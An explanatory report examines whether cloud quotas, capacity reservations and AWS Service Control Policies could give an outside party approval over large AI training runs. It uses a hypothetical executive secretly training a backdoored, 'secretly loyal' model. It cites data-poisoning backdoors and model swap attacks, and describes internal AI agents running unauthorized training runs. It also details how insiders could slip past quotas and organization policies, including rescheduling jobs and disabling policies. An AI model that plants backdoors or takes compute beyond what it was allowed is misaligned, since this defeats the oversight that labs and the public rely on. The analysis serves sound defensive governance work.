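# Cloud quotas and organization policies as outside limits on AI lab computing power

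## Rented computing power and the case for an outside approver

Cloud computing is the rental of computers over a network. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* describes it as a model of access in which customers specify workloads (defined sets of tasks) and cloud providers carry them out. Many AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, get at least part of their computing power this way.

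AI developers rent computing power mostly because of cost. Training a large model takes thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators, chips built for AI calculation such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. The chips need a building, electricity, cooling and fast connections between them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the large upfront expense and the savings from scale lead developers to rent. Developers can rent from hyperscalers, the largest general cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, or from neoclouds, smaller firms that specialize in renting out accelerators.

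A cloud provider can act as an outside check on a lab only where the two are different companies, and they are not always clearly separate. Google is both a lab and a provider, Meta runs its own data centers, and in 2024 Heim and colleagues pointed to close partnerships between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and both AWS and Google Cloud.

### How a lab starts machines

An AWS customer first opens an account, which holds everything the customer rents, and AWS bills the account for it. A large company usually has many accounts, often one for each team or project, and groups them under a single organization. The nearest equivalent of an account on Google Cloud is called a project. Each provider divides its data centers into regions, which are geographical areas such as northern Virginia or Ireland, and the customer chooses a region for each machine.

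A rented machine is called an instance, and it may be a whole physical server or a virtual slice of one. Instances come in fixed types. One AWS type, p5.48xlarge, has eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, so a lab that wants 10,000 H100s needs 1,250 of these instances.

An engineer who needs 1,250 machines writes a program that requests them through the provider's application programming interface (API), the set of commands that outside software uses to operate the cloud. On AWS the command is RunInstances. The program specifies an instance type and a minimum and maximum number of machines, and signs the request with a secret key that belongs to a particular identity in the account. AWS then checks whether that identity has permission, whether the account would exceed its quota (a cap on how much of a resource it may use at one time), and whether the region has enough free machines. Each kind of refusal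 has its own error message, so the engineer knows whether to ask a colleague for permission, ask AWS for a higher quota, or wait for machines to become free. For the biggest runs, labs usually avoid shortages with a capacity reservation, a block of machines that the provider sets aside for one customer for a stated period.

The Atlantic Council describes identity and access management, the part of the cloud that handles permissions, as controlling "who and what" can interact with cloud resources. Access depends more on the key than on who uses it, so a program with a valid key can start machines just as an engineer can.

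### A run that the company has not agreed to

Suppose a lab rents 2,000 of these eight-GPU instances on a one-year contract. Its chief technology officer wants a version of the company's best model that secretly favors his interests, and he persuades three engineers to help, one of whom has administrator rights over the machines. The group takes 1,500 instances, describes the work as an infrastructure test, and trains for ninety days. The board, the safety staff and most of the researchers don't know what the machines are doing.

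This would be a large run. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision common in training. If the group gets 40% of that from 12,000 chips for ninety days (7.8 million seconds), its training compute, the total number of calculations used to train the model, comes to about 3.7 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

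The example is invented, but Banerjee and Aarne (2026) raise the same worry in *AI Integrity*, which examines how someone might secretly tamper with a model. They use the term "secret loyalties" for cases in which the model then schemes for the person who tampered with it. They think governments are the most likely culprits and rate insiders as moderately likely, but they single out executives. Senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that is supposed to catch them. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents. These cases support the claim that a scheme backed by top leaders can get past a company's own checks, but none involved AI, and they are little evidence of how likely an executive is to tamper with a model. Banerjee and Aarne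 also consider junior researchers a risk, because they work directly with the training data and the model and attract less notice than executives do.

A fair objection is that the chief technology officer does not need 12,000 GPUs. Banerjee and Aarne treat poisoned training data as the main way to corrupt a model, and they report an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An insider could slip documents like these into an approved run. So a rule about who may start large runs affects only insiders who need a model of their own, either to use privately or to replace the legitimate one, a replacement Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap attack. Even these insiders may need few machines if they start from a copy of the company's model and retrain it lightly.

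At Google, colleagues might notice a secret run that occupied three quarters of the company's machines, because it would leave them short of computing power. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that the pool for individual researchers already shrinks while the company trains large models, so that they compete for what remains. But researchers who feel a shortage do not necessarily learn its cause, and they may have no standing to ask. Anna Goldie, who left Google to start a company, told The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) that she no longer has to "ask like 10 layers above me for permission" and can simply decide with her cofounder. She meant this as praise for startups, but it also means that in a young lab two people may be the whole approval process.

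The insider may also be an AI system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own models internally, raises the possibility that the only users of an AI system inside a company will be other AI systems. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers build robust tools to detect internal AI agents that badly misuse computing power, for example through unauthorized training runs. Detection may come only after a run has begun, and somebody inside the lab still has to act on it, whereas an approval requirement would apply before the first machine starts.

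### The two-person rule

The two-person rule is an old way of imposing such a requirement. Two authorized people must take part in any dangerous action, and each must understand the procedure well enough to recognize when the other is doing something wrong. The US military applies the rule to nuclear weapons, banks use a version for large payments, and many software companies require a second engineer to review any change to important code before it takes effect.

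The rule's strength depends on how independent the two approvers are. Suppose each would let an improper run through one time in ten. If they decide independently, both will let it through one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). If there is also a one-in-five chance that a common superior can make both of them agree, the chance of approval rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 21%. These figures are only illustrative, but in general a third or a tenth approver under the same superior would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the superior.

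If the approver works inside the lab, an executive can order them to sign, or move them to other work and appoint someone more compliant. The lab's own administrators also run the software that requires a second signature, so they can add a name to the list of approvers or temporarily switch off the check.

There is little public evidence on how well labs' internal checks work, partly because a malicious insider could exploit the details. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) therefore proposes that developers send most of their evidence on insider defenses to regulators in confidence. It also reports that even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot currently defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

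Reporting on OpenAI suggests that an internal promise about computing power can bind a company only weakly. When OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI, it committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. According to Fortune (2024), half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work said that it got far less than that share, out of a regular budget that the company reassessed every quarter. The sources are anonymous, and a safety team receiving too little computing power is a different problem from a secret run. Still, if they are right, management set aside a public commitment, and a private rule about second signatures would be easier to drop.

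The natural fix is to put one of the two approvers outside the company. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses splitting the switch that starts a large training run among several parties, so that none of them could start one alone. It also discusses the objection that a veto over computing power concentrates power in whoever holds it. The objection is a serious one here, because an outside approver who could stop a rogue executive could also stop a legitimate run for commercial or political reasons. The paper calls many of its mechanisms "sketches of possible directions", and it recommends safeguards for controls on computing power in general, such as limits on the information regulators may demand and a right of appeal to the courts.

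### Who can change a limit

Clouds already have many limits on what a customer can start. A limit's usefulness for approval depends on who can change it.

Engineer-level limits are those that the person starting the run can change, such as the number of machines set in a script or the maximum size of a group of machines that grows automatically with demand. These limits catch mistakes. With a limit of 50, a bug that tries to launch 5,000 machines gets only 50, but an engineer who wants 5,000 can raise the limit.

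Only the lab's own administrators can change administrator-level limits. These include the permissions of each identity in the account, each team's share of machines, and the organization-wide rules that AWS calls Service Control Policies and Google Cloud calls organization policy constraints. Three engineers acting alone would run into these limits. The limits would not stop an executive who can instruct the administrators or has recruited one, although he would have to persuade one more person and would perhaps leave a record. Banerjee and Aarne ask for tamper-proof logs alongside access controls, and such logs would keep an administrator from quietly erasing that record.

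Limits on individuals also do little against several people who cooperate, such as the group around the chief technology officer. Researchers at Google Brain, a former AI group within Google, each received credits to buy time on chips in an internal market where the price moved with demand. Goldie told Advisor Perspectives that some of them pooled their credits and spent those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation. Nobody was doing anything sinister, but the example shows how people can get around individual limits by working together.

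Provider-level limits are limits that only the cloud provider can change. The most important is the service quota, which the provider raises on request after an automatic or human review. Others are the provider's stock of available accelerators and the end date of a reservation. No one at the lab can lift these limits without approval from the provider's staff or software, and the lab's chief technology officer cannot fire the person who reviews the request. This is why a cloud provider is a candidate for the second approver.

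### Machines and jobs

A cloud provider's limits apply to renting machines, not to running jobs on them. Once a lab has its instances, a scheduler keeps a queue of jobs and assigns each one to free machines. Slurm, which is free and open-source, is a common choice. The lab installs it, decides which teams have priority, and can change those priorities at any time. Providers also sell managed schedulers, and the Atlantic Council counts platforms that oversee training among ordinary cloud services, but the customer still decides what goes into the queue.

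In the example, the lab is already renting all 2,000 instances. The administrator in the group pauses other people's jobs and gives the new one 1,500 machines. No RunInstances request reaches the provider, and the number of running instances and the bill stay the same. The provider might see a change in hardware use, since Heim and colleagues say that providers can access basic technical data on it. They say providers cannot currently check finer details, such as which data the customer is training on, without direct access to the customer's code and data. A quota would not prevent this, because the group never asked for more than the lab already had.

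If the lab is instead running only 600 instances under a quota of 600, the group needs 900 more. Someone has to ask the provider for them, which gives the provider a chance to find out whether the rest of the company knows. How often a lab is in that position depends on how far its quotas and reservations exceed its everyday use.

A cloud provider might be able to use the limits it controls to act as an independent second approver, so that a lab would need its consent before a large training run. Whether this would work depends on what the provider can see, how much of the lab's computing power it supplies, and whether it would refuse one of its largest customers.

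## Service quotas and how increases are reviewed

AWS's *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints* reports about 3,000 service quotas in each region, across some 250 services. Many of them cap things like storage and network connections, but a training run depends on the few that cap accelerator machines.

### Why providers have quotas

Many customers share the machines in a region, and quotas keep any one of them from taking too many. AWS (2020) gives this as one reason for its quotas, and says they also keep customers from accidentally renting more than they need, for example because of a bug in a program.

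Providers also set quotas to limit fraud. AWS's *Service Limits* (2020) mentions protection from malicious actions meant to increase a customer's bill. In a typical case, a thief finds an engineer's secret key in code published online and uses it to start GPU machines in the victim's account, often to mine cryptocurrency, and AWS bills the victim. If the account's quota for GPU machines is zero, the thief can't start any.

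AWS also says that quotas protect its services from abuse, by which it means programs that send too many requests to its API. None of its stated reasons for quotas concerns the kind of model a customer trains. A quota might still delay a training run that the lab's board doesn't know about, but only as a side effect.

### How AWS counts machines

AWS sets the main quotas for Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), its machine rental service, in virtual CPUs (vCPUs), which are shares of an ordinary processor. This applies even to machines that customers rent for their accelerators. A p5.48xlarge, the instance with eight H100s, has 192 vCPUs. Running 10,000 H100s at once takes 1,250 of these instances, so a lab needs a quota of at least 240,000 vCPUs.

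Each quota covers one or more instance families in one account and one region. The P family has Nvidia's GPUs for training, and the Trn family has Amazon's Trainium chips. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default quota of zero vCPUs for both, and five for the standard families used for ordinary work such as running a website. A new customer therefore can't rent a single H100 on demand without a quota increase.

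These defaults apply to On-Demand Instances, which customers rent by the second with no commitment. AWS also rents out spare machines, called Spot Instances, at a discount, but can take them back at short notice. Spot Instances have their own quotas, which are also measured in vCPUs and also start at zero for P and Trn machines, according to AWS's *Spot Instance quotas*.

*AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant* (Jamison, 2026), a set of instructions for an AI assistant that AWS publishes in its library for startups, lists separate quotas for SageMaker, AWS's managed service for training models, and for Capacity Blocks, which are advance reservations of accelerator machines. An account with a P quota of 100,000 On-Demand vCPUs and another of 50,000 Spot vCPUs could run 150,000 in all. A lab can also combine the quotas of several accounts, and no On-Demand quota caps the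 company as a whole. It can combine quotas across regions too, although a single large run usually needs its machines close together.

All generations of P machine draw on the same On-Demand quota, so a customer who gets an increase for one GPU can use it for another. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* recommends using this to keep a request "small and flexible". In its example, a customer asks for enough vCPUs to test two p4dn.24xlarge instances, whose A100 GPUs date from 2020, and later swaps them for one p6-b200.48xlarge, which has eight of Nvidia's much faster Blackwell B200 GPUs. Both setups use 192 vCPUs, so the customer doesn't need another increase.

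### Filing a request

Anyone whose account identity has the right permission can request a higher quota. The lab's administrators decide who gets that permission. In the example of the chief technology officer who wants a secretly loyal model, the administrator in his group could file the request or give the permission to one of the other engineers.

If the lab is already using its full quota of 600 instances and the group needs 900 more, the lab has to raise its P quota from 115,200 to 288,000 vCPUs. AWS's *Requesting a quota increase* sets out the steps. The customer opens the Service Quotas page in AWS's web console, picks the region and the quota, and submits a new value. A program can do the same through the API. In AWS's example, the API request includes a service code, a quota code and the desired value, but not a purpose or the name of anyone at the company who has approved the increase.

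To increase a quota that doesn't appear on the Service Quotas page, the customer opens a case with AWS Support. According to AWS's *Request a service quota increase*, the customer describes the request in writing and can attach files. A lab could attach a letter from its board, but AWS does not list one as a requirement.

AWS records the account number and the identity that sent each request. According to AWS's *Service Quotas User Guide* (2024), the console shows open requests and those closed within the past year, so lab safety staff with console access could find the group's request there. They may not be able to tell from the record who was behind it. In AWS's example, the sender is the account's root user, an identity with full access that comes with every new account and that several people at a company might be able to use.

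### What AWS grants automatically

Many quota increases happen without human review. EC2 automatically raises On-Demand and Spot quotas as a customer's use grows. AWS says it usually approves smaller requests for increases automatically and sends larger ones to AWS Support, but it does not give the threshold between the two.

Since 2025, AWS customers have also been able to have software request quota increases for them (AWS, 2025). According to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management*, once a customer turns the feature on, it requests an increase when the account's use passes 80% of a quota, and again at 95%, without opening a support case. It works only for quotas that support automated approval, may apply stricter criteria than staff would, and gives no detailed reason for a refusal.

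For the lab with 600 instances, the feature would have requested an increase when the lab passed 480 instances and again when it passed 570. If AWS can raise the P quota this way, the lab might already have a quota above 600 when the group decides to start its run, without anyone at either company having considered it. A provider that wanted its staff to approve growth in a lab's accelerators would have to exclude accelerator quotas from automatic increases.

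AWS says that manual requests go to AWS Support for human review, where staff can consider the account's particular circumstances. This seems to conflict with its statement that it usually approves small increases automatically. Perhaps software approves what it can and staff review the rest. An increase from 115,200 to 288,000 vCPUs would very likely go to staff, since it would cover 7,200 more H100s.

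### What reviewers ask and why they refuse

AWS does not publish a checklist for its reviewers, but the advice on its sites suggests what they want to know. AWS tells customers to name the instance types they plan to use and say whether they will run them at the same time. In Rebelo's *Quota increase appeal*, a thread on AWS's question-and-answer forum, an amateur 3D modeler contests a refusal and is told to explain his work, why he needs that instance type, and how long and how often he would use it. Jamison's assistant collects the use case, the expected workload size and how long the customer needs the machines.

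The chief technology officer's group could answer all of these questions truthfully. Jamison offers "Large-scale AI model training" as an example of a use case, which describes a secret run as well as an approved one. The reviewer would learn that the lab wants 900 more p5.48xlarge instances for ninety days to train a large model, which is an ordinary request from an AI lab. To find out that something was wrong, the reviewer would have to ask who else at the company knew about the run.

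A decision usually takes a few minutes to a few days. Jamison says AWS approves most requests within 15 minutes to 48 hours, while AWS says an increase might not take effect for a couple of days. Some customers wait much longer. In *New account stuck at 0 TPM/RPM for all Bedrock models* (2026), a customer complains that two support cases went 16 days without a response. Quota requests don't get priority support, though a customer in a hurry can contact AWS. A lab that spends heavily on AWS probably waits less, because it has staff at AWS it can call.

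Support can approve a request, deny it or approve part of it. In the Bedrock thread, the customer quotes a refusal in which AWS recommended "building more account history" and said the quota system protects the account from unexpected costs. The refusal concerned how much text he could process through Bedrock, AWS's service for using other companies' AI models, and not GPUs. The customer was unconvinced because his quota had been zero from the start and he only wanted the default that AWS advertises.

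Refusals of GPU requests follow a similar pattern. Jamison attributes them to too little usage history and to requests for too large an increase. In *AWS limit increase denied*, an older post on a forum for people learning machine learning, a user reports that AWS turned down a request because demand for GPU machines was high. *How can I get GPU quota?* describes a company that could not get a quota for a single machine with eight A100s, although it had used AWS lightly for years. AWS told the writer to take the matter up with an account manager. He also had access to the accounts of some multinational companies with quotas for thousands of GPUs in the same regions, and he did not believe that AWS had run out.

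Customers who get what they ask for have little reason to post about it, so these threads can't show how often AWS refuses requests. They do suggest that reviewers worry about whether the customer will pay and whether AWS has the machines. A large AI lab's years of heavy use and large bills ease the first worry and make a sudden increase in its demand look normal.

AWS's published quota guidance includes no safety criteria, such as how capable the model might be, whether the lab has tested it for dangerous abilities, or whether the lab's leaders have agreed to the run. Reviewers already ask about the use case and could ask about these matters too, but AWS has not told customers to expect such questions.

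### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud counts accelerators directly. A project has a quota for each model of GPU in each region, so a customer who wants 10,000 H100s needs a quota of 10,000, and another quota caps the project's GPUs across all regions. TPU quotas depend on the TPU version and location. Like AWS, Google sets separate quotas for spot machines. Because each GPU model has its own quota, a customer with quota for an older GPU needs a new quota to move to a faster one, which makes Google's quotas a better guide to computing power than AWS's. Google seems to refuse requests for much the same reasons as AWS. In SRR's *Change GPU quota on Google Cloud Platform*, a customer with a five-day-old account quotes Google's explanation as "insufficient service usage history". In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, a contractor with a long billing history still got automatic refusals. Google's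 sales staff told him they could do nothing because his project did not belong to an organization.

Azure applies two vCPU caps to each subscription, its rough equivalent of an AWS account. One covers a family of machines in a region, and the other covers all machines in that region. A customer who wants more accelerators may need increases to both. Spot machines have a separate cap. As on AWS, software approves some increases within minutes and support staff handle others. The two providers' vCPU figures are not comparable. Azure's machine with eight H100s has 96 vCPUs, so 10,000 H100s take 120,000 vCPUs on Azure and 240,000 on AWS.

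### Permission and machines

A quota gives a customer permission to rent machines, but the provider may not have any free. A lab can have a quota for 10,000 H100s on a day when the region has 300 free. For such shortages, AWS's *create_capacity_reservation* recommends trying again later, looking in another data center zone or asking for fewer machines.

A bigger quota costs nothing, because AWS charges only for the machines and services a customer uses. AWS advises customers to request 10% to 30% more vCPUs than they plan to use. For a lab with 2,000 eight-H100 instances, a 30% margin is another 600 instances, or 4,800 H100s. The group inside the lab could rent those without asking AWS for another increase, if the machines were available.

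Customers who need to be sure of getting machines reserve them. AWS has several products for this, with confusing names. A regional Reserved Instance, for example, is a discount in return for a one-year or three-year commitment and does not reserve any machines.

An On-Demand Capacity Reservation that starts immediately sets machines aside for a customer. The customer asks for a number of instances of one type, and EC2 either provides them or refuses for lack of machines or quota. AWS then bills for the instances, used or not, until the customer cancels the reservation, which it can do at any time. AWS's *Reserve compute capacity with EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations* states that these reservations count against the On-Demand quota even while the machines are idle. A lab therefore needs enough quota before it can reserve machines, and the quota review may take place months before anyone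 starts a run on them.

In 2024 AWS added capacity reservations that begin on a future date, which need its approval. AWS's *Concepts for Amazon EC2 Capacity Reservations* says customers can request one between 5 and 120 days ahead and recommends at least 56 days. The customer states how many machines it needs, when it needs them, and how long it commits to keeping them, with a minimum of 14 days for most machine types. EC2 then assesses the request, typically within five days, and marks it as scheduled or unsupported. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Future-dated Capacity Reservations Now Supports Cancellation* (2026) says customers can now cancel these reservations, sometimes for a charge.

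Of the products described here, a future-dated reservation looks most like a request for consent before a run. The customer declares the size and dates in advance, and nothing starts until AWS agrees. AWS says it considers multiple factors and lists four: the forecast supply of machines, the length of the commitment, how early the customer asked and the size of the request. The list may be incomplete, but all four concern supply. AWS offers these reservations for eight instance families, which do not include P and Trn, the families with the chips that matter most to AI labs.

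For P and Trn instances, AWS sells Capacity Blocks. The customer says how many instances it wants and roughly when, AWS offers a price that depends on supply and demand, and the customer buys the block. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML*, a customer can reserve a block of up to 64 instances for as long as six months, up to eight weeks ahead. AWS does not assess the customer's plans as it does for a future-dated reservation. The account still needs a separate quota, and several of these quotas are zero by default, according to a list compiled by AWS Fundamentals, an independent site.

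According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, AWS begins shutting down any remaining instances in the last half hour of a Capacity Block so that it can give the machines to the next customer. A group that wanted to train for longer would have to buy another block. When an ordinary reservation expires, by contrast, its instances keep running and the customer keeps paying.

The same guide's edition for AWS's European cloud gives a limit of 256 instances per customer across several blocks, or 2,048 H100s if all are p5.48xlarge. This is too few for the largest training runs. Labs that need tens of thousands of accelerators usually sign multi-year contracts for them, which settle most of the capacity questions that a quota review would cover.

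### From a quota to training compute

Laws on advanced AI set their thresholds in training compute, so it helps to convert a quota into FLOP. The conversion is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time in seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from one another and sometimes fail.

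In this example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has to finish in 90 days (7.776 million seconds) on H100s. Nvidia rates the H100 in AWS's p5 instances at 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations a second) in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Nvidia also advertises 1,979 teraFLOP/s, but that figure applies only when the chip can skip many calculations in which one of the numbers is zero, which ordinary training doesn't allow. The utilization of 35% is an assumption, slightly more cautious than the 40% in the earlier example of the secret run. A p5.48xlarge has eight H100s and 192 vCPUs, according to Jamison's list.

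At 35% of its peak speed, one H100 performs about 2.69 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a lab would need about 37,200 chips to perform 10²⁶ operations in that time. These chips fill 4,650 instances, which use about 890,000 vCPUs. At 50% of peak speed, the lab would need only 26,000 chips.

Suppose AWS refuses to go above 240,000 vCPUs. The lab can still run 10,000 H100s, which at the same utilization reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 33 days and 10²⁶ in about 334. Running the machines doesn't use up the quota, so the lab can continue for as long as it pays. A quota therefore limits how fast a lab can train a model, but not the total computation it can use.

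Speed still matters to a lab because its rivals may release something better within 334 days, and it could not use those machines for anything else in the meantime. An insider who wants a private model might be more patient, but it would be hard to hide 10,000 GPUs for a year from colleagues who want to use them.

The same calculation gives a very different result for the newer B200, which Nvidia rates at about 2,250 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about 16,300 chips, or 2,040 instances and 392,000 vCPUs, if utilization stays at 35%. The table shows how far a quota of 240,000 vCPUs goes with three generations of Nvidia GPU. The A100's speed is 312 teraFLOP/s.

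| GPU | AWS instance | vCPUs per instance | GPUs the quota allows | FLOP in 90 days | Days to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | p4d.24xlarge | 96 | 20,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 530 |
| H100 | p5.48xlarge | 192 | 10,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 334 |
| B200 | p6-b200.48xlarge | 192 | 10,000 | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | 147 |

A lab that replaces its H100s with B200s on AWS more than doubles its training speed under the same quota. AWS has no reason to review the change, because the number of vCPUs is the same. If AWS had approved a quota for 10,000 H100s in 2024, it would in effect have approved 10,000 B200s as well, provided it had them to rent. To limit training speed through quotas, a provider would have to count chips by speed, or at least by model, as Google does.

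European Union law sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations to define the models they cover. A 2023 US executive order also required developers to report to the government above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

These thresholds apply to total computation, however long the developer takes to reach them. California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can pass the threshold months after its first training run ends. To keep a lab from reaching 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, AWS would have to limit it to about 9,200 H100s (220,000 vCPUs) or about 4,000 B200s (97,000 vCPUs). Under either limit, a lab that kept training the same model would still pass the threshold early in the second year.

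A customer could also reach a large total through the smaller products. Using H100s for all 256 Capacity Block instances for the full 182 days would provide about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the European threshold, and the customer could buy this time through offers on a web page. To apply such a threshold, a provider would have to add up the hours each chip has worked. It could do this from its billing records, but those would also include the lab's experiments and the machines that serve its users, so the provider would need some way to tell which hours went into which model.

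## AWS Service Control Policies

A service quota caps how many accelerator machines one account can run, but a lab may have dozens of accounts, each with its own quotas. A lab on AWS can control which accounts may start accelerators at all by writing a Service Control Policy (SCP), a rule that limits what users in an account may do, regardless of their own permissions.

Service control policies (SCPs) are a feature of AWS Organizations, the service that groups a company's accounts. Each organization has one management account, and the rest are member accounts. Administrators can sort member accounts into organizational units, which work like folders under a single top level called the root. They can attach an SCP to the root, a unit or a single account. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, SCPs are available only in an organization that has turned on all features. A company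 that uses AWS Organizations only to combine its bills can't use them.

### How AWS decides a request

When an engineer asks for a machine, the engineer's own permissions must allow it. The account's administrators write those. The SCPs at every level above the engineer must allow it too: on the account, on each unit that contains the account, and at the root. What remains is the overlap:

what a user can do = own permissions ∩ SCPs at the root ∩ SCPs on each unit ∩ SCPs on the account

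An SCP never grants anything. An engineer with no permissions can't start a machine even if every SCP above allows every action.

A level of the organization blocks an action if any of its SCPs denies it or if none allows it. By default, each level has a policy called FullAWSAccess that allows every action. A lab can keep this policy and add denials for specific actions, or replace it with a short list of permitted actions. AWS warns that removing FullAWSAccess without a replacement makes every action in the member accounts fail.

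The table shows whether four requests for an accelerator machine would succeed at a lab whose language team has an account inside a research unit.

| SCPs at the root | SCPs on the research unit | SCPs on the language account | Engineer's own permissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | Allow everything | Allow everything | Start machines | AWS goes on to check the quota |
| Allow everything | Allow everything | Allow everything | None | Refused |
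| Allow everything | Allow storage only | Allow everything | Everything | Refused |
| Allow everything, deny accelerators | Allow everything | Allow everything | Everything | Refused |

In the third case, no policy mentions accelerators. The research unit's SCPs don't allow them, and the broader policy on the language account can't change that. In the last two cases, the engineer has full administrator permissions in the account, but these don't override the SCPs.

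### A policy that keeps accelerators in one account

Administrators write SCPs in JSON, a common text format for structured data. This one denies accelerator machines to every member account except the one that the lab uses for training:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "AcceleratorsOnlyInTraining",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "ec2:RunInstances",
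        "ec2:StartInstances"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": {
          "ec2:InstanceType": ["p*", "trn*"]
        },
        "StringNotEquals": {
          "aws:PrincipalAccount": "111122223333"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

**Version** is the edition of AWS's policy language. Its date is the same in every current policy and is unrelated to when the lab wrote this one.

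**Statement** opens the list of rules, which has only one entry here. **Sid** is a label the author chooses to help administrators tell rules apart.

**Effect** makes the rule a denial, which overrides any permission an account's administrator has given.

**Action** lists the commands the rule covers, which are RunInstances and StartInstances (which restarts stopped machines). AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* includes both commands in a policy that AWS uses to stop new computing.

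**Resource** restricts the rule to instances. Its value is an address in AWS's format, and the asterisks stand for any region, any account and any instance.

**Condition** contains two tests, and the denial applies only if a request meets both. StringLike matches any instance type whose name begins with "p" or "trn", including the p5.48xlarge, which has H100s, and the newer p6-b200.48xlarge. StringNotEquals matches any request from an account other than 111122223333, which stands for the training account.

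If the lab attaches this policy to the root, engineers in the language account can still rent ordinary machines but not H100s. The policy doesn't affect engineers in the training account. A stricter lab could add "g*" to the list, because AWS's G machines also have GPUs, but labs mostly use them for lighter work than large training runs. It would also want a matching rule for SageMaker, which has its own command for starting training jobs.

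An SCP like this can refuse all P machines, but it can't allow 600 and refuse the 601st. A quota can cap the number, so the two limits work better together than either does alone. If accelerators are confined to one account, that account's quotas become the company's quotas. The lab could also confine them to one region, since policies can test which region a request is for. In the example of the lab with 600 instances, any growth in its On-Demand H100s would then need a higher P quota in that account and region, and anyone watching the lab's demand would know which quota to watch.

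A mistake in such a policy could stop legitimate work across the company. AWS recommends checking which services each account uses and testing an SCP on a few accounts before attaching it to the root. The lab could use CloudTrail, AWS's log of the commands that users and programs send, to see which accounts had been starting P machines.

### Denying quota requests

The lab can also restrict who asks AWS for more machines. This statement could go into the same policy:

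```
{
  "Sid": "OnlyApproversRequestQuota",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotLike": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/quota-approver"
    }
  }
}
```

The action is the command that files an increase request with Service Quotas. The condition exempts one role, quota-approver. A role is an identity that a permitted person or program takes on temporarily, so the lab might let only two members of its safety team use this one. Everyone else in the member accounts could still look up quotas and past requests, because the statement denies only filing, so other staff could see a request they had not expected.

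If any administrator could add people to the exempt role, the denial would have little effect. AWS faces the same problem with the roles it places in some customers' accounts. It protects them with an SCP that denies a dozen actions on those roles, including changing their permissions and who may use them, to everyone but one management role. A lab could protect its quota-approver role in the same way.

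The chief technology officer's group, which needs 900 more instances, now has to persuade someone on the safety team to file the request, because the group's own engineers no longer can. That person would probably want to know what the machines are for, which AWS's form doesn't require. But the person is still an employee of the lab, and the chief technology officer may be their boss. The policy doesn't change AWS's own review, and it covers only requests from the lab, so EC2 can still raise a quota automatically as use grows.

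### Whom an SCP binds

AWS lists who falls under SCPs and who doesn't:

| Who sends the request | Does an SCP apply? |
|---|---|
| Users and roles in a member account, including its administrators | Yes |
| The root user of a member account | Yes, apart from a few tasks |
| Users and roles in a member account that the company has made a delegated administrator | Yes |
| Users and roles in the management account | No |
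| Service-linked roles | No |
| Users from accounts outside the organization | No |

An account's root user, the identity with full access to the account, is unrelated to the organization's root. Nothing inside the account can restrict the root user, but an SCP can. The tasks an SCP can't deny the root user are minor, such as registering for an Enterprise support plan or setting up certain email records, and none involves training a model. So a lab can use an SCP to keep accelerators out of a member account even if someone there has the root user's password.

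AWS exempts service-linked roles, which its services use to act in a customer's account, from service control policies (SCPs) so that those services can work with AWS Organizations. Users from outside accounts are instead subject to resource control policies (RCPs), which limit what anyone can do to the organization's resources. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* lists the services these policies cover, and EC2 is not among them. RCPs exempt the management account's resources, just as SCPs exempt its users.

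The management account's exemption matters most for a lab, because the account's users control SCPs without being bound by them. By default, only the management account can write, attach and detach SCPs, but it can delegate this work to chosen member accounts. SCPs limit what a delegated administrator does with machines, yet the administrator may be able to edit those same SCPs.

Either of them can also disable SCPs for the whole organization, according to AWS's *Disabling a policy type*. This detaches every SCP from every account, unit and root. AWS keeps the text of the policies but no record of where they were attached. If the lab turns SCPs back on, each account starts with only FullAWSAccess, and an administrator has to reattach the other policies by hand. A lab that relies on SCPs therefore needs someone to check that they are still in force, because even if SCPs were off for only a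 minute, its accounts would stay unrestricted until someone noticed and reattached the policies.

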